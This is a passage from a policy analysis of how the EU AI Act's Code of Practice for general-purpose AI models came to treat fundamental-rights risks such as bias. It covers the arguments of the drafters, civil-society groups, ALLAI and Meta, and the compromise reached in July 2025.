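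The drafters' legal reason for the change was that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and bias also occurs in less advanced models. The politicians who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, argued that a model's capabilities, or its size and reach, determine only whether the duties apply, and that once they do, the provider must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. They told the Commission's vice-president that voluntary assessment "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

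The letter is credible evidence of what the negotiators wanted, since its eight signatories included the lead negotiators for Parliament and the Spanish presidency. Its argument about the text is weaker, because the signatories quoted the part of the definition that lists fundamental rights but omitted the part that requires a link to high-impact capabilities. However, Recital 110 supports them because it explicitly mentions discrimination.

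*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) states that the negotiators took that recital "intentionally and almost entirely" from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Laura Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser. The odd phrases common to both texts had already made this borrowing likely. The G7 code lists weapons and self-replication in the same passage as bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, so the EU Code's drafters had selected from a list that contained both kinds of risk.

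The rights organisations also challenged the drafters on scientific grounds. CDT cited Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked them to judge the writers. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice. CDT concluded that such risks do emerge from high-impact capabilities.

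The experiment shows that some bias grows with scale, which is a good reason to test for it in large models. Smaller models are biased too, so a strict reading of the drafters' criterion could still exclude bias. But if the drafters had applied the criterion that strictly to every risk, the compulsory list might have been very short, since GPT-4's smaller predecessors already posed most of the dangers in its system card.

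They also argued that other laws were better suited to these harms. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, they reasoned that a developer cannot know every later use of its model, so the companies that build applications should answer for rights violations. CDT had the better argument on this point. It replied that the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and that the Digital Markets Act contains no assessment of fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A small company selling recruitment software can test it for discrimination but cannot retrain the underlying model.

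Sixteen organisations and individuals made a related complaint in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The drafters had defended their choice by saying it would make compliance easy, because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories answered that all but one of those frameworks lacked meaningful provisions on human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that the drafters had taken over these gaps by building on company practice.

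Both sides cited the *International AI Safety Report*. The Code's drafters had used its interim version to help select their four risks. The joint letter quoted the full version, which describes intimate images made without consent, child abuse material and biased outputs as well-established harms. CDT also noted that the report classes privacy and environmental harm as "systemic risks", but this does not support its case because the report uses the term in a different sense from the Act.

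Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues stressed that the harms they described were "already happening today", unlike "theoretical or long-term existential risks". The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so either kind can take priority. Harm that is certain to affect 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a million have the same expected number of victims. But researchers can count the first kind of harm, while the probability of the second is usually a guess. The drafters put more weight on severity and their critics put more on evidence, a choice that cited research could not have settled.

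The July 2025 text was a compromise. ALLAI welcomed the end of the distinction between selected and other risks. Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify a model's systemic risks, and they have 15 days to report a serious incident that infringes those rights. A company must still always assess the four specified risks, but it may conclude that a risk to rights is not systemic in its case. Legislators addressed one of the disputed harms separately by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

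### Too little or too much

ALLAI still thought that the final Code required too little of companies. It objected that each provider sets its own limits for acceptable risk, and argued that a systemic risk should never be acceptable. The first objection is serious because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in setting generous limits. A ban on accepting any systemic risk would be hard to put into practice because no test can reduce the probability of misuse to zero. The Act also requires the remaining risk of high-risk systems to be "acceptable".

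ALLAI also criticized the provisions on outside evaluation, which a company may skip if its model is similarly safe to an existing one or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. ALLAI pointed out that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. Companies must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, contrary to ALLAI's claim that they need not report on a specific model before release. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days, but only with an interim report that justifies the decision to proceed.

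Some critics blamed the drafting process. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations had taken part, but ALLAI said that the last stages included closed workshops with model providers and that those outside industry had little influence. Several members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022) had identified a similar problem in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, finding that the provisions of the Commission's 2021 proposal did not reflect the views it had gathered in two earlier consultations.

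The chairs and vice-chairs considered their chapter the best framework of its kind but insufficient by itself. In an accompanying statement, they asked for regular updates, for example every two years, and a protected channel for employees to report dangers to the AI Office. They also wanted a unit to follow technical developments, because this was "nobody's job" at the AI Office.

Industry raised the opposite objection. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained in July 2025 of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. This dispute was more about law and cost than about science. The scientific case against detailed rules is easier to find in the work of the JRC, whose staff had documented how unreliable many benchmarks are and whose editors warned that many problems had no accepted solution. Companies can cite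 these doubts to argue against enforcing unreliable tests, while safety researchers can cite them to argue against relying on such tests when deciding whether to release a powerful model.

The drafters responded to this uncertainty in the chapter's recitals by acknowledging that the most effective methods were still an "evolving challenge" and invoking the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are missing or poor. Companies may use a different method if they can show that it is at least as safe and more efficient. The drafters also assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better criterion.
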